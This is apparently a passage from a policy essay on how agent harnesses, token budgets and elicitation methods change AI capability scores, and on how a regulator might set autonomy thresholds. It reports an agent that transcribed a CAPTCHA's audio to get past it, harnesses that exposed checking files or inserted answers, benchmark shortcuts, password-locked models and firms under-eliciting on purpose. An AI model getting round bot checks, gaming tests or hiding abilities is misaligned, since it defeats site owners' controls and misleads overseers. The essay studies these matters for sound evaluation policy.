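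Li and colleagues also read the records of individual runs to find out why a harness suits one model but not another. Much depended on whether the harness reported a failure in a form the model could use. Pi's command line has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting until the whole run expires. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in Pi, which often avoided this problem.

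A harness can prevent a model from correcting a mistake that it is able to diagnose. On one image-editing task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, made the same mistake in two harnesses by starting the program GIMP without telling it to quit. In Pi, the command hung and the run timed out after 40 minutes with no output. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that the edited image already existed, checked it and passed.

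In another case, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off a website, and in three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent a message to continue. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle and finished the task. A statute on autonomy would have to specify whether to measure what a model can do without human help, which the higher score shows, or what it does when left to itself, which the lower scores show.

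In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ranking reversals among another group of models, with better control over chance. They tested four models in each of four general harnesses, matched the tool permissions and budgets, and ran every task four times. Including some extra configurations, they collected 52,168 runs over six benchmarks. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex. In OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, MiniMax's score roughly doubled to 63%, while DeepSeek's fell slightly to 32%.

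The largest score difference between harnesses was on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long contexts. MiniMax scored 13% in Pi and 87% in Codex. Almost any threshold a legislature might choose would fall between those scores.

### Measuring whether a harness suits several firms

*When Agents Fail* also defines a measure, called fit, that could help a regulator check for equal elicitation. It is based on *J*, a model's average score in one harness on one benchmark, counting a run as zero unless it ended normally and delivered something the scorer could read. The fit of model *m* in harness *h*, *F*(*m*, *h*), is *J* divided by the model's best *J* on the same benchmark in any harness tested, averaged over all benchmarks. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a fit of 0.8 means that the model's scores in that harness were, on average, 80% of its best for each benchmark.

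To summarise a harness over several models, Zhang and colleagues take the geometric mean, multiplying the *n* models' fits together and taking the *n*th root:

Cross-Model Fit(*h*) = 100 × (*F*(*m*₁, *h*) × … × *F*(*mₙ*, *h*))^(1/*n*)

In an ordinary average, an excellent result for one model could offset a terrible result for another. The geometric mean penalises such uneven results, so it suits a test that has to be fair to every firm.

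OpenCode ranked first, with a Cross-Model Fit of 87.5. Its fits for MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6 were 87, 87 and 89 out of 100, so on average it favoured none of them. Codex scored 73.6 overall, with fits of 72, 60 and 91. Using Codex as the common test harness would favour Qwen, and Kimi's developer would have good reason to object. OpenCode still ranked first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark.

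OpenCode's excellent overall fit is an average that includes some large gaps, which weakens the case for it as a reference harness. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax scored only 21% in OpenCode, against 87% in Codex. If a legal test used OpenCode and tasks like LOCA-Bench's, it would badly understate MiniMax's ability, so a regulator would have to calculate fit on the law's own tasks. Fit is also measured relative to the best of just four harnesses, so a model that did badly in all four could still have a high fit.

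Counting crashed runs would not reliably expose a poor fit between model and harness either. On ClawMark, a test of office work lasting several simulated days, Kimi scored 12% in Codex and 70% in OpenCode, even though every Codex run ended normally with an output the scorer could read.

### Studies that found smaller differences

Other experiments found effects of a few points. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act, for example by checking that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. They ran each of five models in the harness associated with its family and in a shared ReAct harness built with Inspect. Each model attempted the same 570 interactive cases three times in each harness.

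Four models scored higher in their family's harness: GPT-5.6 by 4.7 points, DeepSeek-V4 by 4.4, Claude Opus 5 by 4.2 and Qwen3.8 by 2.8. GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower in its own. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the 95% confidence intervals include or touch zero, so chance could explain those differences. The ranking hardly changed. Claude and Qwen swapped the top two places, with less than a point between them in either setting, and GLM came last both times by a wide margin.

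Two harnesses can produce similar totals but different results on many individual tasks. Lin and colleagues counted a case as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. Qwen solved 75 cases only in its family's harness and 59 only in Inspect, so the results differed on nearly a quarter of the cases. A regulator testing one ability, such as moving money without supervision, could find a much larger harness effect than in the overall score.

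*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared three open-source coding harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, using the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. With Qwen, tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, from roughly 28,000 in Goose to 1.15 million in OpenCode.

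The small difference in pass rates depends on a generous token budget. Vats and Golev limited each run to 15 minutes but set no limit on tokens. If a statute allowed 100,000 tokens per task, most runs in Goose would probably still finish, while many in OpenCode would stop partway, so the difference in token use would lead to a difference in scores. Vats and Golev acknowledge that some of the 40-fold difference in token use may come from how each harness counts tokens. They also gave all three harnesses largely the same instructions, including a shared set of working methods, which removed one of the ways harnesses normally differ.

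The strongest evidence that the model matters more than the harness comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional projects in 55 fields. Agents carry out the projects on a computer with both a command line and a graphical desktop. The choice of model accounted for roughly three times as much spread in scores as the choice among well-engineered harnesses. *Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026), a post about the same benchmark, gives a range of 18 points between models in one fixed harness, and of 5 to 6 points between harnesses for a fixed model.

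How much the harness matters relative to the model depends heavily on which models are compared. In the paper's results table, 14 models run in the OpenClaw harness fully pass between 4% and 21% of tasks, but the lowest scores come from much weaker models. The three flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google range only from 14% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.7's score varies by about the same 7 points across three harnesses, from 13% in Claude Code to 20% in Cursor. An autonomy threshold would mostly matter for leading models, and for those the harness affected scores about as much as the model did.

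In the same table, but outside the main comparisons, the harness made a larger difference for GPT-5.4, which passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, its own developer's harness. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 in all four general harnesses that Sun and colleagues used for both (OpenClaw, Cursor, Droid and their own ALE-Claw), though by just 0.3 points in Cursor. So changing the harness can reverse the ranking of leading firms' models, but it does not always do so.

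### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

Starace predicted roughly that more capable models would be less affected by the choice of harness, but found this only on the easier questions. On those, with the spoiled runs left out, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, Anthropic's models from smallest to largest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus gained as much from a better harness as Haiku did. If capable models did cope with any reasonable harness, the problem would fade as models improved, and legislators could settle for a simple reference harness.

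*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for completed parts of each task. Models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness. The rank correlation between average score and variation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every better model varied less than every worse one. It was still −0.67 without Qwen3.8, an outlier whose scores ranged over 39 points.

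But the pattern was much weaker when only a complete solution counted. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and one of the steadiest, yet the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% to 32%, depending on the harness. For GLM-5.3, the range was 22% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3 on partial credit in all seven harnesses, but GLM-5.3 completed more tasks in full in four of them. A legislature that wants a ranking to stay the same across harnesses has some reason to prefer partial credit, although a threshold for autonomy seems to require finished tasks.

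The difficulty of the tasks may explain why these results point in different directions. A model that already solves nearly every task can't gain much from a better harness, and one that solves almost none can't lose much from a worse one. Opus got over 80% of Starace's easier questions right in all three harnesses, which left little room for a gap. In *Finding the Right Fit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 3% and 10% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on the harness, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points. A sensible legislature would choose tasks that leading models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, since other tasks couldn't separate autonomous models from the rest. The harness can also change scores most on those tasks, so it will probably remain a problem near the threshold, even as its effect disappears on older and easier tests.

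### ARC-AGI-3 and the line between a setting and a harness

November 2026 results for two of the strongest public models show how the harness can change scores and rankings. The models took ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize organisation's reasoning test made up of interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup, according to verified ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

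Under equal procedure, with both models in the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude scored 79%, almost 9 points more than OpenAI's model. A regulator using that setup with a threshold of 75% would restrict Claude and clear OpenAI's model, which can score 100% with a setup adapted to it. Comparing that 100% with Claude's 79% would reverse the ranking, but it would meet neither standard of fairness, equal procedure or equal elicitation, because only OpenAI's model had an adapted setup. Equal elicitation would require a similar effort for Claude.

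ARC Prize has a policy for such cases. As Noqta, a technology website, describes it, the main leaderboard should list models with their reasoning settings, not full harnesses like Codex or Claude Code, and should use one method for all providers. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow "general-purpose API settings available to all API users", provided that entrants report settings and cost. (An API is the interface through which customers' software uses a model.)

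A statute could borrow this distinction, permitting features that any customer can switch on but not software that a firm writes just to raise or lower a test score. That wouldn't guarantee equal elicitation, because firms offer different features. If one firm's API automatically preserves a model's earlier reasoning and another's leaves that to the customer's harness, a rule that allows settings but not harnesses helps only the first firm.

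### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. The same harnesses moved Claude Opus 5's score by 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4 but by only about 11 on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. In command-line work, programs can hang and file edits can fail at many points, and a harness can handle these problems well or badly. In *Agents' Last Exam*, by contrast, about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and timeout or retry rules can't supply missing professional knowledge. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, fits this explanation because it found that picking the best harness brought gains comparable to picking the best model.

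Huang and Sun suggest that harness effects on Terminal-Bench are large partly because some harnesses cheat. They cite an audit which found that harnesses had exposed the checking files or inserted answers into the model's context. Replacing one entry's tainted runs with clean ones lowered its pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%.

Scores also depend on whether a harness has the tools a model tends to call. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8 repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, although it could have read the same files through the command line, as other models did. It averaged 26% in Goose and 65% in OpenCode, which has such a tool. A study that gives every harness the same tools will miss effects like this one. Sun and colleagues added an identical set of desktop controls to each of their harnesses, which may be one reason they found smaller differences.

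The studies also set different budgets and tried different numbers of harnesses. Adding a harness can widen the range between a model's best and worst scores but never narrow it, so seven harnesses will tend to give a bigger range than three, particularly if one of them is poor. Chance also widens the range, because even equally good harnesses would get slightly different measured scores. A gap of 4 points, like GPT-5.5's on Starace's easier questions, is therefore weak evidence of any harness effect.

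With few tasks, chance can also hide a real effect. Vats and Golev ran Qwen in Goose on 50 tasks and measured a pass rate of 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 62%. Their result is compatible with no harness effect or with one of more than 10 points. The same caution applies to the finding by the Belgian research centre imec that three coding harnesses solved between 44% and 53% of its tasks.

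### How large an effect can flip a verdict

Switching harnesses changes the verdict on a model when the threshold lies between its scores in the two harnesses. A 5-point effect can therefore change the verdict only for models within 5 points of the threshold. Many models may be that close, because competing firms often release models of similar ability.

In *Harness-Bench*, the average scores of nine of the ten models varied by less than 10 points across the seven harnesses. But with a threshold of 68%, in the middle of the range where most of the scores cluster, eight of the ten models would pass or fail depending on the harness. With a threshold of 50%, only Qwen's result would depend on the harness, and at 75% no model's would. The importance of the choice of harness therefore depends as much on where the legislature sets the threshold as on how much the harness changes scores.

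The small differences that Lin and colleagues measured could be just as decisive. If the threshold were 60%, Claude, GPT and Qwen would reach it in their families' harnesses, with scores between 60.7% and 62.6%, but none of the five models would reach it in Inspect. Switching from the product-harness rule to Inspect as the reference harness would therefore put three firms' models below the threshold because of differences of less than 5 points, which might be due to chance.

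Repeating tests in one harness reduces random error but doesn't show how much the harness affects the score. If a regulator ran every task a hundred times in Pi, it would get a very precise estimate of how Claude performs in Pi but would learn nothing about how Claude performs in OpenHands. To find out whether a verdict depends on the harness, the regulator has to test the model in another one.

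## Requiring the strongest known elicitation

The strongest-elicitation rule legally requires testing in more than one harness. The regulator restricts a model if its best score across the harnesses in the set *H* reaches the threshold θ. A statute could impose this rule in one line by requiring tests "with the best methods known". But the verdict on a model near the threshold would then depend on who has to know a method and by what date, how much the method may cost, and who decides whether the search for methods was good enough.

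### What counts as known

If only public knowledge counts, *H* contains the published harnesses, and two laboratories can draw up much the same list. But developers often have better harnesses of their own. When METR (2024) published elicitation guidelines and some baseline agents, it said it expected AI companies to have significantly better agents. A firm could pass the test in public harnesses while its own engineers ran the model in a stronger one every day.

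Counting the methods that the firm itself knows closes that gap but penalises firms for studying harnesses. A firm that studied them closely would have to report a higher score than a rival that didn't, even if their models were equally able. The legislature could also count methods that the firm should have known about, but in practice this would bring back the public list. A regulator that tests many firms' models will also learn about harnesses that most of those firms have never seen.

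| Harness | If public knowledge counts | If the firm's knowledge counts | If the regulator's knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free harness on a public leaderboard | In *H* | In *H* if the firm knew or should have known of it | In *H* |
| The firm's own unpublished harness | Not in *H* | In *H* | In *H* once the firm discloses it |
| A rival's secret harness | Not in *H* | Not in *H* | In *H* if the regulator has seen it |

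The hardest of these cases is a rival's secret harness. Suppose Firm C has a model that scores 55% in every public harness but 64% in one that Firm A keeps secret, and the threshold is 60%. If the regulator restricts the model because of the 64%, Firm C can't check the result without seeing Firm A's trade secrets. If the regulator clears it, Firm A's staff may still be able to make it work autonomously. It is probably fairest for the regulator to base its verdict on methods that are public or that Firm C already knows, and to use what it learns from rivals to decide which models to test again. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards and developer communities for new methods, but concede that this gives an imperfect view because some people have reasons to hide their improvements.

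The date matters because someone may publish a better technique a week after the test. If *H* is fixed on the test date, the firm has complied with the law, but the clearance may already be false. If *H* keeps growing, no clearance is ever final. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats new agent frameworks and elicitation methods as reasons to test a model again after release. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that developers who keep a model secure on their own servers can repeat the tests as harnesses improve and respond to the results. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, so a late retest would mostly reveal risks after the chance to withhold the model has passed.

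Some methods work only at enormous expense. A model might finish 58% of tasks at $10 each, or 62% at $10,000 each if the harness runs a thousand copies and picks the best answer. A law that counted the second figure would restrict the model for performance hardly anyone would pay for. But large token budgets cost much less. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

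A statute could set the limit as a cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $10 each costs $200 per success. That is cheap for work that takes an expert 20 hours, provided the user can tell which attempt succeeded. OpenAI recommends considering cost per success as well as the success rate, since a low rate can still matter if repeated attempts are affordable. Unlike a limit in tokens, a limit in dollars would allow more search each year as token prices fall.

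All these answers depend on who applies them. A firm that judges whether its own search was adequate will tend to find expensive methods unreasonable. A court looking back two years later may find a technique obvious even though it was published a week after the test. A regulator that names the harnesses and budgets in advance avoids both problems but misses anything not on its list.

### The argument for a thorough search

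The case for the rule has three premises:

1. The purpose of the law is to control what people can get a model to do.
2. After the test, people will run the model in better harnesses than the tester used.
3. A test in a weak harness will therefore clear some models that people can push over the threshold.

If all three are true, the tester should use the strongest harness available.

The first premise is false for a law that covers only products as sold. It's also doubtful when a firm offers its model only inside a locked product, since customers can't change the harness. METR replies that someone could steal the model, or the firm's own employees could modify it. METR also worries that a developer might adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that harder. These are good reasons to test a locked model thoroughly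 if its escape would be a disaster, but weaker ones if the law is meant to address ordinary commercial use.

A deeper problem is that any model can pass with enough help. A harness that contained the answers to every task would give a perfect score to a model that could only copy text. Less obvious kinds of help also raise scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models submit repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions added 25 percentage points when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where a user can run the code, but much less so for an open-ended research question. The first premise should therefore cover only harnesses whose help would also be available in real use, on tasks their builders have never seen.

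Good evidence supports the second premise when the tester's harness is basic. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosing the harness, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Programs can now make some of these improvements automatically. The program in *AutoSaddler* (2026) revises the harness using records of failed runs, and the revised harness scored 9 to 10 points higher than the starting one on three agent benchmarks.

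A sceptic could answer that many such gains shrink or vanish on new tasks, which is how *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) summarises earlier studies. But some survive. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, had AI models improve simple harnesses and then scored the results on tasks the models had never seen. They measured each improvement as a share of the room available:

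*g* = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Working in a shared coding harness, Claude Opus 5 achieved a *g* of 0.63 on office documents, 0.48 on web research and 0.29 on command-line tasks. The starting harnesses were deliberately untuned, so these gains show how much a weak test can miss, but outsiders might find less if the tester had already used a good harness.

If the legislature rejected the third premise and instead accepted a weak harness with a lower threshold to compensate, no single allowance would suit every model, because elicitation gaps differ too much between them. In the invented two-firm case, the gap was 19 points for Firm A's model and 1 point for Firm B's. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 41% would catch every model like Firm A's, but it would also restrict a model with a 1-point gap whose best score was only 42%.

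### How testers elicit a model's abilities

Much of elicitation is reading failed runs. METR's procedure starts with the best harness available, which must at least let the model reason in text, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context. (METR also recommends fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.) Testers run the model on a set of development tasks, work out why it failed, fix the most important causes and run it again. They then measure it on separate test tasks.

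How testers treat a failure depends on its cause:

| METR's name | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model waits for approval from a user who isn't there | Fix it, even if it first appears on a test task |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then let remaining failures count |
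| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and let the rest count |

When a test run hits a spurious failure, METR lets testers fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. This brings the score closer to what a determined user would get, but it relies heavily on testers' judgement. METR acknowledges that the score can be too high if testers wrongly class failures as spurious, and too low if they miss some that would be easy to fix. It describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. For a legal test, fixing the problem and rerunning the task seems much safer than counting a failed run as a success.

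AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds practices from experimental science. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of tuning, and report changes that didn't help as well as those that did. AISI wants the negative results so that its teams don't repeat each other's work. In a legal dispute, these results would also show what a firm had tried.

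The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is stricter than METR about the final test. It recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. Testers use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks to see how the model behaves. They use a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks to compare prompts and settings. They use the remaining 20–30%, the evaluation set, only for the reported score and don't look at it during tuning.

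That split would leave a small test suite with too few tasks for a legal verdict. If a suite has 100 tasks, the evaluation set might have 25. With one run per task, the measured success rate of a model that really succeeds 60% of the time would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 evaluation tasks. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says a large suite needs a smaller share for tuning. A regulator who adopts the strongest-elicitation rule should therefore expect to pay for many new tasks.

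The separation is necessary because choosing a harness by its test score inflates the score, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 55% in each of ten harnesses, and each harness is tried once on the same 50 tasks. Chance alone would spread the measured scores, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the errors in those scores were independent, the best of the ten would average about 66%, well over a threshold of 60%. Errors on the same tasks are partly shared, so the real inflation would usually be smaller. On a fresh set of tasks, the winning harness would score about 55%.

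Tuning can also fit the harness to particular tasks, for example by adding a hint that helps with only one of them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), scores improved when a program revised a harness and the researchers tested it on the same tasks. The program then tuned on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 10 more used to pick the best version and the remaining 34 used to test it. There was no significant improvement on those 34 tasks, where changes from the original harness ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

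*Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that even a sealed evaluation set misses, because they depend on a pattern found throughout the benchmark. If every task kept its checking program in the same folder, for instance, a harness that exploited this would do just as well on the held-out tasks. The paper's remedy is to vary the test procedure as well as the tasks. A regulator could do this by changing details such as folder layouts and answer formats between the tuning set and the evaluation set.

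### Why the best known score is only a lower bound

Let *H*\* be the set of all harnesses that anyone could build, including those nobody has thought of. The known harnesses *H* are part of it, so for any model and budget

max over *H* of *s*(*m*, *h*, *b*) ≤ max over *H*\* of *s*(*m*, *h*, *b*)

Testers can measure only the performance they manage to elicit, so a low score shows only that nobody has gotten the model to reach the threshold yet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. The strongest-elicitation rule can therefore make false clearances rarer but can't rule them out.

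How reliably elicitation bounds a model's risk depends on who will use the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* treats testers as stand-ins for outside users. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, so the terrorists are unlikely to get more out of it than the team did. But no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A clearance is therefore much more reliable for a model with a limited group of users than for one that anybody can download and build on.

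The token budget raises the same problem. OpenAI reports that increasing it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents carry out a long series of attack steps. A score of 40% that rose by that proportion would reach almost 64%. If the threshold were 60%, the regulator would clear the model at the lower budget and restrict it at the higher one, even with the same harness.

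One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that three of the five models tested on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were beyond it. The much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high score.

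On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If *k* is the gain per doubling and *b*₀ the starting budget, then roughly

*s*(*b*) = *s*(*b*₀) + *k* × log₂(*b* / *b*₀)

With a *k* of 3 points, a model that scored 52% at 10 million tokens would reach 55% at 20 million, 58% at 40 million and 61% at 80 million. The formula gives no stopping point until the score approaches 100%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, however, nearly doubling the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. A legislature that wanted a test with a natural stopping point could choose tasks like these, but the test might miss abilities that appear only in long, exploratory work.

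### When an evaluator may stop

Once a model has reached the threshold on held-out tasks, the tester can stop, because further searching can't undo that result. The law should limit the number of tries on those tasks, or the selection error described above will return. Deciding when to stop searching is a problem only when the regulator wants to clear a model.

Evaluators could stop when more effort brings little improvement. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues would have them continue until they see no more spurious failures and their returns diminish, and ideally until no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. METR's procedure has a more definite end for work on the development tasks. Testers must fix or patch every spurious failure, then either deal with all the major types of failure or deal with the top five and find that new types keep emerging. A reviewer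 could check this from the records, although two reviewers might disagree about what counts as a type.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives a numerical test for the budget. It compares the score *y* at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

*g*₍cap₎ = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is an estimate of how many points a tenfold increase in tokens would add, and the paper calls anything below 1 point weak remaining growth. That is a very fine standard for a court to apply, because it amounts to a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling of tokens. In a test of 100 tasks with five runs each, 0.3 points is one or two runs, so a single late success could decide whether the tester had to continue.

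A flat curve in one harness also doesn't show that the curve would be flat in another. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved 42% of the questions when they spent all their tokens on one long run. When the same number of tokens was split across ten shorter runs, at least one run succeeded on 61% of the questions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, splitting the tokens this way added only 3 percentage points.

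The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on its hacking tests, proposes using cost per success to guide the choice of token budget. With a very small budget hardly any run succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this cost is lowest. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but the success rate may keep rising with more tokens, so the method doesn't show the limit of the model's ability. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

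A statute would do better to base the duty to continue testing on whether more testing could plausibly bring the score to the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and a model scores 20%, gaining 3 points with each doubling of the budget, the tester can stop, because reaching the threshold would take more than 13 doublings. A model at 58% with the same growth needs one more doubling, so the tester should continue. This rule depends on a forecast, and AISI is still developing ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but it would concentrate effort on cases where more testing could change the verdict.

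The search for a harness needs its own limit. *HarnessOpt-Bench* shows what a bounded search could look like. An AI model working in a coding harness gets a starting harness and may evaluate its changes up to 100 times on a development set of tasks and up to 100 times on a validation set, within a token cap. It sees detailed records for the development set but only total scores for the validation set. It must then nominate one final version, which a separate server scores on a sealed test set. The system keeps every version for audit.

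Searchers given equal limits still got different results. On office documents, with the same coding harness, Claude Opus 5 achieved a *g* of 0.63 and GPT-5.6 Terra only 0.14. If the starting score were 40%, the first searcher would find a harness that scored 78% and the second one that scored 48%. With a threshold of 60%, the verdict would depend on which searcher was used. A regulator could require the same searcher for every firm, though it might be better at finding harnesses for some models than for others. Dependence on the searcher is also the rule's main weakness in reproducibility, because a second laboratory can easily rerun the winning harness but might never have found it.

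### A firm's incentive not to find out

Under this rule, every improvement a firm finds makes its own model more likely to be restricted. The firm can assign inexperienced staff to the test, stop early, or class a fixable failure as a real limit of the model. None of this requires a false statement, and the result looks the same as an honest search that found nothing.

Good records make such behaviour easier to detect. The international network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. METR wants a written explanation of every failed test run, and it suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts to check that the tester classified each failure properly. It also has a rule that excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures should never lower the total score, and it treats any such drop as evidence of gaming.

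Firms are unlikely to keep such records in enough detail unless the law requires it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests and found that none did well at detailing the elicitation conditions. A statute could make the full log a condition of clearance, so that a firm with gaps in its records would have to repeat the test.

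Outside reviewers still depend on the developer for much of what they know. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model, a guide to setting up Codex and answers to a questionnaire. Such a guide can save testers weeks of work, but they can't easily tell whether the developer has left out its best methods. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication, which would be hard to defend if the result decided whether OpenAI could sell the model. A regulator could address both problems by giving evaluators a legal right to obtain information and publish their verdicts, with exceptions for trade secrets and security.

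A developer's statements can still be useful. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's guidelines also ask testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. If the law penalized false statements, such a declaration would deter a firm from hiding a good harness. But a firm that had never looked for one could sign it truthfully, so the law would also need to set a minimum standard of effort.

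METR suggests ways to check the elicitation effort directly. A second team can try to beat the first team's score. Testers can also try their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers can't bring out an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. A regulator could use such exercises to license evaluators.

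A minimum standard of effort costs small firms proportionally more. METR designed its procedure so that a small, experienced team could complete it within a month. At AISI's average of $10 for a long run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 per harness, or $50,000 for ten harnesses. Many firms would probably find it harder to hire the skilled staff than to pay for the tokens.

Letting small firms do a shorter search would produce more false clearances among their models, because outsiders can put those models into the same harnesses as a large firm's. It would also give small firms an unfair advantage. Public funding would avoid both problems by paying for the full search. Alternatively, the regulator could do the search itself and charge firms according to revenue, which would also take the work away from developers, who gain from a low score.

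A legislature also has to decide what happens when someone later beats the official score. Automatic liability could punish a firm for failing to anticipate a harness that had not yet been invented, but a firm that could never be held liable would have little reason to search hard. The legislature could therefore separate the model's status from the firm's liability. The regulator would restrict the model as soon as a sound test put it over the threshold, whoever found the harness. It would fine the firm only if it found from the log that the firm had skipped a required harness, stopped before the required budget or concealed something it knew.

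## Requiring a frozen reference harness issued by the regulator

Under the reference-harness rule, laboratories don't have to search for the best harness. A second laboratory doesn't have to be as inventive as the first, because it only has to install and run the regulator's harness, *r*. But this works only if the regulator freezes much more than the harness program.

### What the regulator has to freeze

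| Part of the test | What the regulator has to fix |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tool definitions | The exact text, including error messages |
| Context handling | When the harness shortens the history, and what it keeps |
| Retries and stopping rule | How many answers a model may submit, and what the harness does when a response hits the length limit |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and the test machine's processor and memory |
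| Framework version | An archived copy of the harness and everything it depends on |
| Model settings | Model version, reasoning effort, randomness, maximum response length |
| Serving provider | Who runs the model, and with what software and hardware |
| Network access | Which addresses the agent can reach |
| Scoring | Tasks, checking programs, number of runs, and the formula for the final score |

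The serving provider is easy to overlook, but it can change a model's score. Providers run a model's weights with a program called an inference engine, which *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies as a largely undocumented source of variation in scores. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems ranged over 16.6 percentage points across five engines, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared companies that host open models and found that some cut responses short or returned errors. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A regulator using that host could have tested the model at the wrong level without knowing it.

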